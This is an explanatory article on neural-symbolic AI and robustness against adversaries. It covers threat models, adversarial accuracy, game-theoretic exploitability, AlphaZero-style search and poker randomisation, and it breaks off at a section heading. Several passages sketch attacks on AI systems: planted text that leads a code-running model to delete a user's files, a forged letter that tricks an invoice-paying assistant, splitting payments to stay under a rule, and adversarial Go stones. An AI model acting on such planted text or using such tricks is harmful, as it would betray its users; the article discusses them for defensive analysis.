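# Neural-Symbolic AI in Strategic and Adversarial Settings, and Whether It Can Make Language Models More Robust

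## What is neural-symbolic AI, and what does robustness to an adversary mean?

Neural-symbolic AI (also written neurosymbolic or neuro-symbolic) combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with programs that manipulate explicit symbols by fixed rules. Researchers have built such systems since the 1990s. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) describe the field as a family of frameworks, which includes game-playing programs, theorem provers and image classifiers that learn under logical constraints. The field has no sharp boundary, and Belle and Marcus leave open whether a chatbot that runs Python code belongs to it in the same way as one that calls a logic solver.

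Some researchers argue that a neural-symbolic hybrid with strategic reasoning and multi-step inference would be hard for an adversary to defeat. This security claim is difficult to assess without clear definitions of its terms, especially "robust."

### Neural networks and symbolic engines

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights, arranged in layers of simple units. Training runs the network on examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and it produces whole answers by repeating that prediction. A network usually outputs a set of probabilities, and nothing in the calculation rules out an answer that breaks a rule its builders care about. Belle and Marcus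 count this among the main limitations of purely neural systems, which also need a lot of data, are hard to interpret, and lose accuracy when conditions differ from those of training.

A symbolic engine works on explicit symbols by fixed rules. Theorem provers, constraint solvers, game solvers and search procedures are all symbolic engines. A small example comes from Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Cognitive AI Systems*, who illustrate logical operations with the rule that every carnivore is a mammal:

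for every x: carnivore(x) → mammal(x)

Suppose a logic engine holds this rule and the fact carnivore(rex), where "rex" names a particular dog. The engine substitutes rex for x, finds the rule's condition among its stored facts, and adds a new fact, mammal(rex). If it also holds a rule that every mammal breathes air, it can derive from the new fact that Rex breathes air. The same input always gives the same conclusion, and a person can inspect every step.

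Engines of this kind can be sound, meaning that whatever they derive follows from what they were given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* states that in a sound system no deduction leads from true premises to a false conclusion. A sound engine can still reach a false conclusion if one of its premises is false. The rule above is false, because a crocodile eats meat but is a reptile. Given the fact carnivore(croc), the engine will derive mammal(croc) and still be sound, because the conclusion follows from the rule and the fact.

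Philosophers also apply the word "sound" to arguments. In that sense, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, an argument is sound only if it is valid and all its premises are true, so the crocodile argument is unsound. Here the word always refers to the engine. The difference matters for security because an attacker who cannot corrupt the derivation may still be able to insert a false premise.

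According to Scientific American, symbolic engines reason well and have clear workings, but to handle messy material such as human language, they would need enormous rule databases that are hard to build and slow to search. Most hybrids therefore use a neural network for reading, recognition and guesswork, and a symbolic engine for whatever people can state exactly.

### Three ways of joining them

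In one common arrangement, a neural network suggests steps and a symbolic engine checks them. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for olympiad geometry problems, pairs a language model that suggests ideas with a deduction engine that works out what follows from them. A related system, AlphaProof, searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is correct. A bad suggestion from the network wastes time in these systems, but it does not end up in the proof.

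The same arrangement appears in office software. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, catalogue thirteen ways of coupling language models with rules. In one of them, "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose", the model proposes an answer or an action, and executable rules accept it, reject it with a reason or narrow it. They contrast such couplings with the simpler design in which a developer writes the rules into the prompt and asks the model to apply them. In their scheme, the engine treats the model's text as data and never runs it unchecked. Whether a claim is accepted depends on evidence the rules can check, such as whether a supporting quotation occurs word for word in the source document, rather than on the model's stated confidence. This check catches invented quotations, but it would not catch a forged document that really contains the quotation.

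In software or robots that act in the world, the checking layer is often called a shield. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a component that can intervene during operation and also during training, where it prevents unsafe experiments. A shield can guarantee only that the system meets its specification, the formal statement of what it must or must not do, and only if certain assumptions about perception and the environment hold. This group also loosely includes systems in which a language model translates a question into logic for a solver to answer. The solver can reject a malformed translation, but it cannot detect on its own that a well-formed translation is wrong.

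In another arrangement, the network evaluates while the engine searches. The best-known example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its engine uses tree search, looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) explains that one network identifies moves worth examining and another estimates how good a position is, and that together they make an otherwise impractical search feasible. The chess program Stockfish also combines a network with tree search.

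The engine in these programs applies the rules exactly, so it never considers an illegal move. But its evaluations are learned estimates, and nothing verifies them the way Lean verifies AlphaProof's proofs. Searching hard over a learned estimate is also risky. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, reports that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

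The remaining approach builds the rules into the network's training. Ordinary training reduces the error on examples. Here the developers add a penalty for breaking the rules:

total loss = error on examples + λ × penalty for breaking the rules

The number λ sets how much weight the rules get in training. If the network assigns a picture a probability of 0.9 for "carnivore" but only 0.2 for "mammal", the carnivore rule produces a penalty, and training pushes the two probabilities towards agreement. Yang and colleagues cite Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks as representative methods. They also describe a variant in which layers of the network are built around the rules, so that the rules play a part when the network is used as well as when it is trained.

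If a rule only adds a penalty to the training loss, nothing checks whether the outputs follow it after training. Belle and Marcus warn that rules in the loss "may not be obeyed after training", and Marra and colleagues distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it. A network may also satisfy a rule in an unintended way. Marra and colleagues discuss a driving system that must stop at red lights and for pedestrians. Since both require the same action, the network can learn to represent pedestrians as red lights and still make every decision correctly. The fault appears only when an engineer reuses the learned concepts in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for people.

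The most widely cited of the finer classifications is by the computer scientist Henry Kautz, who distinguished six types. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) restates them as a scale of increasing integration. Conventional neural networks are at the bottom, AlphaGo is an example of Type 2, Logic Tensor Networks are an example of Type 5, and Type 6 is a full fusion of the neural and symbolic parts, which according to Kautz no existing system had achieved. Several other taxonomies have appeared since, and the field has not settled on any of them. For security, it is more useful to ask which part of a hybrid makes the final decision when the system is running, and what that part accepts without checking.

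### Adversaries and threat models

An adversary is a person or program that chooses inputs or moves to make a system fail. What an adversary can achieve depends on what it is allowed to do, so security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the adversary knows, wants and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as an integral part of any defence. For a malware detector, the threat model might specify an attacker who wants a harmful program labelled harmless. The attacker may alter the program in any way that leaves it working, and can submit programs and see the verdicts, but has no access to the detector's weights.

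Without such a statement, a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false, because an attacker who may rewrite the network's weights always wins. Figures from different threat models also cannot be compared. For example, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other physical systems, describes a hidden trigger planted during training and a printed patch that makes a robot fail at its task. The success rates of these two attacks measure different risks.

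Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the adversary knows nearly everything. The defender may keep a small, replaceable secret, such as freshly drawn random numbers, but should expect the design of the defence to become known. A serious test therefore uses an adaptive attack, one designed or retrained against the particular defence under test. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility". Many attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which indicates the small change of input that would raise the network's error fastest. Some defences scramble this signal, an effect called gradient masking, and standard attacks then fail even though the harmful inputs still exist. An attacker who understands the defence can find those inputs by other means, for instance by sending the model many queries and recording the answers. If the system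 is a hybrid, an adaptive attacker can study the rules, the engine and the interface as well as the network.

Worst-case robustness is how well a system performs against the most damaging input or opponent that the threat model allows. Ordinary testing measures it badly. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the difference, but an adversary may be able to find the failing case directly instead of sampling at random.

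### Three things called robustness

Much of the disagreement about hybrids comes from the use of one word for three measurements.

The mildest is accuracy on varied inputs, such as photographs in poor light, questions in unfamiliar wording or sensor readings with noise. The variation can be severe, but nobody has picked it to cause harm. Let f be the system, x an input and y the correct answer, and let c(x, y) equal 1 if f answers x correctly and 0 if it does not. Then

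accuracy = average of c(x, y) over the test inputs

Varied test inputs make this a harder examination, but it remains an average.

Accuracy on deliberately altered inputs is a stricter measure, usually called adversarial accuracy. For each test input the adversary may substitute any x′ that lies within a permitted distance ε of the original x:

adversarial accuracy = average of [ minimum of c(x′, y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

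D measures distance. For images, it is often the largest change to any single pixel, and small enough changes are assumed to leave the correct answer the same. An input counts toward adversarial accuracy only if the system answers correctly for every permitted alteration. Carlini and colleagues give the general form of this quantity, which uses any measure of loss in place of right and wrong. Adversarial accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, because the adversary may also leave the input alone, and it can be far lower. Carlini and colleagues note that small alterations often reduce the accuracy of superhuman classifiers to that of random guessing.

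Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 pictures correctly, but 60 of those 95 can each be altered in some permitted way that makes the classifier mislabel them. Its accuracy is 95% and its adversarial accuracy is 35%. Researchers normally can't check every alteration, so they run an attack and count the failures it finds. If a weak attack finds only 20 of the 60, the reported adversarial accuracy will be 75%. The reported figure is therefore an upper limit on the true one, and stronger attacks bring it closer.

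The third measurement is resistance to an opponent who acts in turn. A chess player, a poker player, or a person trying over many messages to talk a chatbot out of its instructions sees each response and chooses the next move accordingly. Adversarial accuracy scores each altered input separately, so it can't measure resistance to a sequence of moves. Game theory provides the appropriate tools.

### Nash equilibrium and exploitability

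In game theory, a strategy is a complete rule for choosing moves, possibly with some randomness. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a fixed average payoff, called the value of the game, against any opponent, even one who knows the full strategy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits John von Neumann with the first proof, in 1928, that such strategies exist. The guarantee does not generally hold in games with three or more players, or in games where the players' interests partly coincide.

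Most real players fall short of equilibrium, and exploitability measures by how much. It is the amount above the value of the game that the best possible opponent can win from a fixed strategy s:

exploitability(s) = [ maximum of u(t, s) over all opposing strategies t ] − v

Here u(t, s) is what the opponent wins on average by playing t against s, and v is what the opponent would win if both sides played an equilibrium. The strategy t that maximizes u(t, s) is the best response to s. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) scores a pair of strategies by averaging this quantity over the two player positions.

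In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the value of the game is 0. One player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Another chooses all three equally often. The table gives an opponent's average winnings per round.

| The opponent always plays | Against the rock-heavy player | Against the uniform player |
|---|---|---|
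| Rock | ½ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Paper | ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.25 | 0 |
| Scissors | ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = −0.25 | 0 |

Mixing the three moves only averages these numbers, so the best response to the rock-heavy player is to always play paper. The rock-heavy player's exploitability is 0.25, which means an expected loss of 250 points over a thousand rounds against that response. Uniform play is the equilibrium strategy and has an exploitability of zero. On average it loses nothing to any opponent, but it also wins nothing, even against one who always plays rock.

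The rock-heavy player breaks even against a uniform opponent and beats one that always plays scissors. In a tournament with only those two opponents, it would appear to have no weakness. Timbers and colleagues found the same effect in Leduc poker, a small version of poker used in research. They trained a player with a standard learning algorithm. It lost about 0.72 units a game to a near-equilibrium player, but a best response would have won about 2.4 units a game from it. By that measure, the trained player was slightly more exploitable than one that chose its moves at random.

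Exploitability can be computed exactly only for fairly small games, because the calculation has to traverse the whole tree of possible play. Timbers and colleagues describe it as barely feasible for a form of two-player poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, and out of reach for Go, with roughly 10¹⁷⁰. They instead hold one player fixed and train an opponent to beat it. The amount that opponent wins is a lower bound on the true exploitability, so failing to find a weakness does not prove that there is none.

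The measure also distinguishes poorly between programs in games that end in either a win or a loss. A superb chess program that loses to one line of play and a program that resigns on the first move are both maximally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues suggest telling them apart by recording how much training an opponent needs to learn to beat each one.

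## Why might a hybrid resist an adversary better than a neural network alone?

The case for hybrids as a defence rests on four claims:

1. A neural network relies on patterns it learned from examples, and an adversary can construct inputs on which those patterns fail.
2. A rule that a symbolic engine enforces holds for every input, including inputs that nobody anticipated.
3. Looking several steps ahead exposes traps that do not show in the present situation.
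4. An equilibrium strategy limits what a player can lose, whoever the opponent is.

If all four are true, a network combined with a logic engine, multi-step inference and strategic reasoning should be harder to defeat than the network alone.

The first claim has strong support, since small alterations to an image can defeat even superhuman classifiers. The logic engine supplies the second, and multi-step inference, such as a game program's tree search or a chain of deductions, supplies the third. Suppose the rules let an office assistant read confidential files and send email. A check on single actions will pass both, but a planner that looks two steps ahead can detect that the assistant could email a confidential file to a stranger.

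The last claim comes from strategic reasoning. The equilibrium guarantee applies only to two-player zero-sum games and to moves the game's rules allow, so a perfect poker strategy does not protect against an opponent who can see the player's cards.

Even if all four claims are true, they give reason to expect that a hybrid will resist an adversary better, but they don't prove it, because each claim concerns a different part of the system and an adversary needs only one weak part.

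### Reliability and enforced rules

Artur d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, argues for hybrids on grounds of reliability. A language model feeds each word it produces back in as input, so small errors accumulate, and a small change to a question can lead to a very different answer. He cites tests in which changing only the names in a problem sharply affected a model's reasoning. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a twenty-step chain correctly only about 67% of the time. A logic engine that applies A → B, B → C and C → D adds no error, however long the chain.

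His remedy is a cycle in which researchers extract symbolic rules from a partly trained network, reason formally with them, and build the results back into the network before training it further. In one of his examples, a network learns from pictures which of two towers of blocks is taller, and the extracted rule is that if A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C. Although the network saw a finite number of towers, the rule applies to towers of any height and to handwritten numbers.

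That is true of the rule but may not be true of the whole system. The rule has to describe the network accurately, which d'Avila Garcez calls fidelity. The network also has to describe the world accurately, and he writes that "there are no guarantees" of this. Researchers usually measure fidelity as the share of test inputs on which the rules and the network agree, but an adversary would look for inputs on which they disagree. The cycle also revises rules that the data contradict, so someone who can plant training examples might be able to weaken a rule. d'Avila Garcez supports his case with theory and examples but reports no test against an adversary.

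*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) offers evidence that enforcing constraints helps agents that act in an environment with ordinary tasks. The system maintains a constraint on which actions are possible while the model generates and searches, so the model does not have to infer it again at each step. With this system, open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters (adjustable weights) substantially outperformed larger models that chose their actions directly from images. This result does not show how the system would perform under attack.

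### Military uses

Writers on military uses have an obvious interest in opponents. Hagos and Rawat (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications*, write that hybrids aim at "more robust, adaptable, and flexible AI systems". Their reason is that the two parts complement each other: networks learn from large amounts of data, while symbolic methods handle structured knowledge. They represent a unit of a hybrid with a general formula:

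y = g( f(w·x + b), z )

Here f(w·x + b) is the output of an ordinary neural unit for the input x, z is a rule or other symbolic information, and g combines the two. Hagos and Rawat note that g can take many forms, and the choice strongly affects security. A strong enough signal from a manipulated x can outweigh the rule if g averages its two inputs, but not if g discards every output that breaks the rule.

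Hagos and Rawat compare their survey with twelve earlier works and mention an evaluation resembling a contest for only one of them. That work, from 2005, describes game-theoretic, deception-resistant algorithms that estimate an enemy's actions. Their developers evaluated them in wargames with human participants. Wargames are a reasonable way to test strategic reasoning, but a system from 2005 is weak evidence about hybrids built on modern neural networks.

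### Planning and the Tower of Hanoi

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus bases much of his case for neurosymbolic AI on planning. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he assigns pattern recognition to neural networks and has classical AI help with planning and reasoning. He first discusses *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper in which Apple researchers found that language models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with a few discs but failed with more. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Marcus then discusses a robot study from Tufts University.

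That study, *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), had a simulated robot arm play the puzzle with blocks on three platforms. It compared a hybrid with two versions of π0, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. One version received only the instruction to play Towers of Hanoi, while the other received the steps of a correct plan, one at a time. The hybrid used a neural detector to locate the blocks, a symbolic planner to work out the moves, and small trained networks to carry them out. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

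| Task | Hybrid | Network alone | Network given a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks | 78% | 0% | 0% |

Duggan and colleagues attribute the network's failures on three blocks mainly to movement rather than planning. The robot often missed a grasp, tried again and still failed to reach the right position. The single-move scores fit this explanation. Three blocks take seven moves. If each move succeeded independently at the single-move rate, the hybrid would finish 0.99⁷, or about 93%, of its games and the network alone 0.87⁷, or about 38%. Those figures are close to the observed 95% and 34%. The other version of the network had a correct plan and still finished no games.

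Planning matters more with four blocks, which take fifteen moves. The same calculation predicts that the network alone would finish about 12% of these games, but it finished none and appeared to be replaying the three-block solution.

The network trained on 300 demonstrations of the puzzle, while the hybrid trained on 50 demonstrations of simple stacking, none of which showed a complete solution. This makes the hybrid's four-block result more impressive, but people had labelled the steps in its demonstrations, and its user specified the start and the goal for the planner. Duggan and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks with explicit procedural rules, and Marcus concedes that the system is purpose-built and that the neurosymbolic approach is "not a panacea".

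They also asked general models to write plans from pictures of the blocks. GPT-5 produced an optimal plan in 42 of 50 attempts and an invalid plan in the other eight, while two much smaller models never produced a valid plan. OpenAI has since superseded GPT-5, so these figures do not show how well the best current models plan.

### Why generalisation is not resistance to attack

Duggan and colleagues describe the four-block result as robustness, but it shows only the mildest kind, accuracy on varied inputs. The fourth block made the puzzle longer, but nobody chose it to make the hybrid fail. The hybrid handled the extra block because its planner's rules apply to any number of blocks.

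An adversary could attack the hybrid through its neural detector, which locates the blocks for the planner, without posing a harder puzzle. A printed pattern that made the detector misplace one block could lead the planner to produce a correct plan for the wrong arrangement. The hybrid also failed in 22% of the four-block games without any interference, and an attacker who controlled the conditions could look for what those games had in common and reproduce it every time. Duggan and colleagues did not test such attacks, so their study supports the claim that explicit rules extend to new cases, but it is not evidence for or against the claim that hybrids resist adversaries better.

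### The case against building rules in

Critics doubt that the symbolic part will stay useful. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a pattern across seventy years of AI research. Building researchers' knowledge into a system helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from general methods that use more computation. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed features.

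Sutton thinks this will continue because the world is endlessly complex. He therefore argues that developers should build in methods for discovering structure rather than the structure they have already found. Applied to security, his argument would be that hand-written rules cover only what their writers thought of, while an adversary can try everything else. A network trained on enough attacks might learn defences that nobody could have written down.

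Sutton's argument is against the knowledge that people write into a hybrid by hand. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, so his argument favors a program that combines a network with tree search, or one that approaches an equilibrium by playing against itself.

More recent research suggests that networks may develop symbolic structure without an engine. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked how a network can represent the order of words when it stores a sentence as a vector, a list of numbers. Adding up one vector per word would not work, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same total. A tensor product representation avoids this by multiplying each word's vector f by a vector r for its role in the sentence, such as subject or object:

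representation = W( f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … ) + b

The symbol ⊗ stands for a table of every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r. W then reshapes the result, and b shifts it. Let cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), and ignore the verb. Before W and b are applied, "cats chase dogs" gives a table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and "dogs chase cats" gives one with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Adding the two noun vectors instead would give (1, 1) for both sentences.

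McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the internal vectors of trained networks, then replaced those vectors with its output. Networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters behaved almost as before. With the best way of describing positions, average accuracy was at least 97% for every task and type of network. The researchers found similar structure in seven language models and could edit it. For instance, they moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the network behaved as if given the altered sentence. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, similar edits had the intended effect about 90% of the time.

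*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) claims more broadly that the inference of many kinds of network reduces to a sparse set of symbolic interactions, though it acknowledges that researchers still dispute how far language models encode symbolic logic. If ordinary training produces symbols, a separate symbolic engine might be useful only until networks improve. McCoy and colleagues add that symbols inside a network might tolerate some kinds of noise better than a conventional symbolic program does.

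### The advocates' reply

The evidence for emergent symbols also supports the case for hybrids. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks are only approximately symbolic, partly because their edits did not always work. They also ask why networks with such structure still handle new combinations badly. In earlier experiments they cite, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made errors when it was the object. An approximate rule may be good enough for high average accuracy, but an adversary looks for the cases where it fails. Even a network with perfect internal symbols has no mechanism for blocking a forbidden output.

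Sutton's history has a similar gap because it concerns which methods eventually perform best. A better average isn't enough for a bank that wants certain payments never to go through. Scaled-up learning could make failures rarer but still leave them easy for an adversary to find.

Marcus argues, more combatively, that some of the success credited to scaling belongs to hybrids. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he discusses Claude Code, an Anthropic programming agent whose source code leaked. At its centre he finds a 3,167-line file, mostly if-then rules with 486 branch points, inside a deterministic loop. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He also counts Code Interpreter, which lets a language model run programs, as a hybrid, because the model uses symbolic AI for part of the work when it calls code.

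The leaked code shows that Anthropic uses symbolic machinery, but not how much of the agent's performance comes from it. Measuring that would require comparing the same model with and without the loop. Some readers also think Marcus has changed his position. On Hacker News, an anonymous commenter accused him of first claiming that language models are the wrong approach, then retreating to the much weaker claim that a language model calling a code interpreter is enough for neurosymbolic AI. Another commenter replied with a passage from Marcus's 2018 paper, which had already called deep learning "one tool among many".

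D'Avila Garcez counts an agent that generates and executes code as neurosymbolic, but he does not count a language model just because its inputs and outputs are symbols or because someone wrote it in Python. He also traces the safety concerns about code-executing agents to the unintended consequences of running code that has no formal semantics, meaning no precise account of what it is supposed to do.

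For security, his warning matters more than the label. A Python interpreter enforces only the rules of Python, so if planted text causes the model to write a program that deletes a user's files, the interpreter will run it. If every tool-calling model counts as a hybrid, then being a hybrid does not by itself make a system hard to attack. The security argument applies only where the symbolic part can overrule the network.

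### Assumptions that evidence can test

Where the symbolic part does have that power, its guarantee has a precise form. Let x be the input, z(x) the network's symbolic description of it, and S the specification:

for every input x, the engine allows an action a only if S(z(x), a) holds

The owner wants a to be acceptable given x itself, which also requires z(x) to represent x correctly. For example, an assistant that pays invoices might follow the rule that no payment above £500 may go to an unapproved supplier. If a forged letter leads the language model to record a stranger as approved, z(x) is wrong and the engine allows the payment. The argument for hybrids therefore assumes that the translation into logic is correct, which researchers can test by altering the input and checking whether the translation is still right.

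The attacker could instead leave the records alone and submit ten invoices for £499 each. Every description is now accurate and every payment obeys the rule, but the owner still loses £4,990. The argument assumes a complete specification, one that rules out everything the owner would object to. No engine can supply the missing rule, but an attacker may discover that it is missing.

Search also depends on the accuracy of the network guiding it. A program that looks ahead usually has to stop before the end of the game and rely on the network's estimate of the position it has reached. If that estimate is badly wrong for some unusual kind of position, an opponent can steer the game towards such a position, and the program will play into it despite looking ahead. Researchers can test for this weakness by training an opponent to beat the program. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, has lost to such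 opponents.

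## How do neural networks and search work together against an opponent?

The best-studied combinations of a neural network and a symbolic engine are game-playing programs. Programs like DeepMind's AlphaZero choose moves by tree search, using a neural network to select which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. Games with hidden cards or pieces also need an engine that calculates how often to make each move.

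### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaGo learned partly from 30 million positions in human experts' games and beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Its successor AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), learned only by playing itself. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

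One network takes a position and produces two outputs. The policy output gives each move a probability, called its prior, which indicates how promising the move looks before any search. The value output rates the position for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

The engine then runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The name dates from older programs that judged positions by playing random games from them, which AlphaGo Zero no longer does. The search consists of many simulations, each with three steps:

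1. The program starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree, choosing each by a formula, until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated.
2. The network evaluates that position once, and its priors are stored for the moves available there.
3. The program carries the value back along the path. Each move on the path gains one visit, and the program updates the move's average value.

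In a match, the program plays the move its search visited most often. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

The symbolic part supplies exact results where it can. Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program modeled on AlphaZero, uses the rules of chess to score checkmates, stalemates and other draws, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). Every other score comes from the network.

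The formula for choosing moves within the tree is known as PUCT:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of move a so far, and AlphaGo Zero sets it to 0 for a move the search has not tried. P(a) is the prior, N(a) is the number of visits to a, N is the total visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The first term is larger for moves that have turned out well. The second is larger for moves with a high prior and few visits, and it grows slowly for a move while the search visits others.

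### A good move that the search ignores

Suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B. The network gives A a prior of 0.98 and B a prior of 0.02. Every visit to A returns a value of 0.5, which means a 75% chance of winning if draws are impossible. B is untried, so its value is 0, and c is 1.5. While all the visits go to A, the scores are

score(A) = 0.5 + 1.47 × √N / (1 + N)

score(B) = 0.03 × √N

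| Visits so far, all to A | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.235 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.646 | 0.300 |
| 300 | 0.585 | 0.520 |
| 370 | 0.576 | 0.577 |

The program first tries B after 370 visits to A. If it has time for only 300 simulations, it never examines B, even if B wins by force. The delay grows quickly as the prior falls. With a prior of 0.01, the program would first try B after about 1,300 visits.

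The value output then determines how soon the search returns to B. If the network correctly rates the position after B at 0.9, B's score rises to about 1.19 and nearly all the remaining simulations go to B. In a search of 1,600 simulations, B would end with the most visits, so the program would play it. If the network wrongly rates that position at −0.5, the search will not return to B until it has made about 4,640 visits. Search can therefore correct a bad prior if it has enough time and the value output is right, but it helps little when both outputs are wrong.

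*Impartial Games* (2022) documents a case in Nim, a game in which players take counters from heaps, where search failed to correct a network's mistake. A short calculation on the heap sizes gives the correct move with certainty. In one position, the network gave a losing move a prior of 97.4% and did not rank the winning move highly. After more than four million simulations, the search had still not found the winning move, although the network's value output correctly rated the position after the losing move as bad.

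Raising c widens the search. With c = 2.5, the program in the example would try B after 185 visits, but it would also use more simulations on moves the network correctly rejected. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) uses a version in which c grows with the number of visits, though with its settings c rises by only about 0.08 over 1,600 visits.

The formula applies at every position in the tree, including those where it is the opponent's turn. If the network gives the opponent's best reply a very low prior, the search may miss that reply and overrate the move that allows it. An adversary can look for such positions. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) reports that adding two meaningless stones to the board could make Go programs blunder even when they searched.

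### Training on the search's own results

AlphaGo Zero's network starts with random weights. The program plays games against itself, and for each position it stores the share of visits that the search gave each move, π(a), and the final result, z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + a small penalty on large weights

where v is the network's value output and p(a) its prior for move a. The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, and the second pulls the priors towards the search's visits. If the network gave a move a prior of 0.2 and the search gave it 70% of the visits, training raises the prior. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which produce better targets. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) adds a condition: search improves the policy only as long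 as its value estimates are accurate enough.

Silver and colleagues trained the full program for 40 days, then compared it with its network alone, which played the move with the highest prior. The network alone had a rating of 3,055 Elo, and the full program 5,185. A gap of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, so looking ahead helped greatly against ordinary opponents. In chess, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then a world-champion program, winning 28 and drawing 72. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80 thousand positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

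The same training can make a blind spot worse. If the search in the earlier example stops after 300 simulations, B receives no visits, so its training target is zero and its prior falls further. AlphaGo Zero counters this during self-play by replacing a quarter of each prior with random noise, which occasionally gives a neglected move a much higher prior. But it adds this noise only to moves from the current position, not to those deeper in the tree.

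*When Search Teaches Style* (2025) tested how much a network learns from a rule that makes its search favour moves that answer a forced threat. With the rule switched off, networks trained with it answered such threats 26.3% of the time in Gomoku (five in a row) and 33.8% in Go, compared with 13.8% and 0.6% for networks trained without it. With the rule switched back on, the rate was close to 100%. The networks had learned something from the rule, but they still needed it during play to answer most threats.

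### Why hidden information requires randomness

Because both players see the whole board in chess and Go, a player can safely make the same good move every time a position arises. This isn't safe in poker, where predictable play gives away a player's hidden cards.

A simplified version of Kuhn poker, a three-card game, can show this. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card from a jack, a queen and a king. The first player can check or bet another chip. After a check, the player with the higher card wins the pot. After a bet, the second player can fold and lose the pot, or call by matching the chip, in which case the player with the higher card wins.

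The responder should call with a king and fold with a jack. The queen is harder because the opener may have a king or be bluffing with a jack. An opener who checks with a jack always loses one chip. If the responder always folds the queen, a bluff with the jack wins one chip against the queen and loses two against the king. That is an average loss of half a chip, so the opener should bluff every time. If the responder always calls with the queen, the opener should stop bluffing and bet only kings, collecting an extra chip from every queen.

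The responder's safest strategy is mixed: call with the queen one time in three, at random. A bluff then costs the opener

½ × 2 + ½ × (⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1) = 1 chip

on average, the same as checking, so the opener gains nothing by bluffing more or less often. In equilibrium the opener bluffs with a third of its jacks. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, give the same reason for randomising in larger games: an adversary who knows a fixed strategy, or has learned it from past play, can easily exploit it.

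### Regret matching and counterfactual regret minimisation

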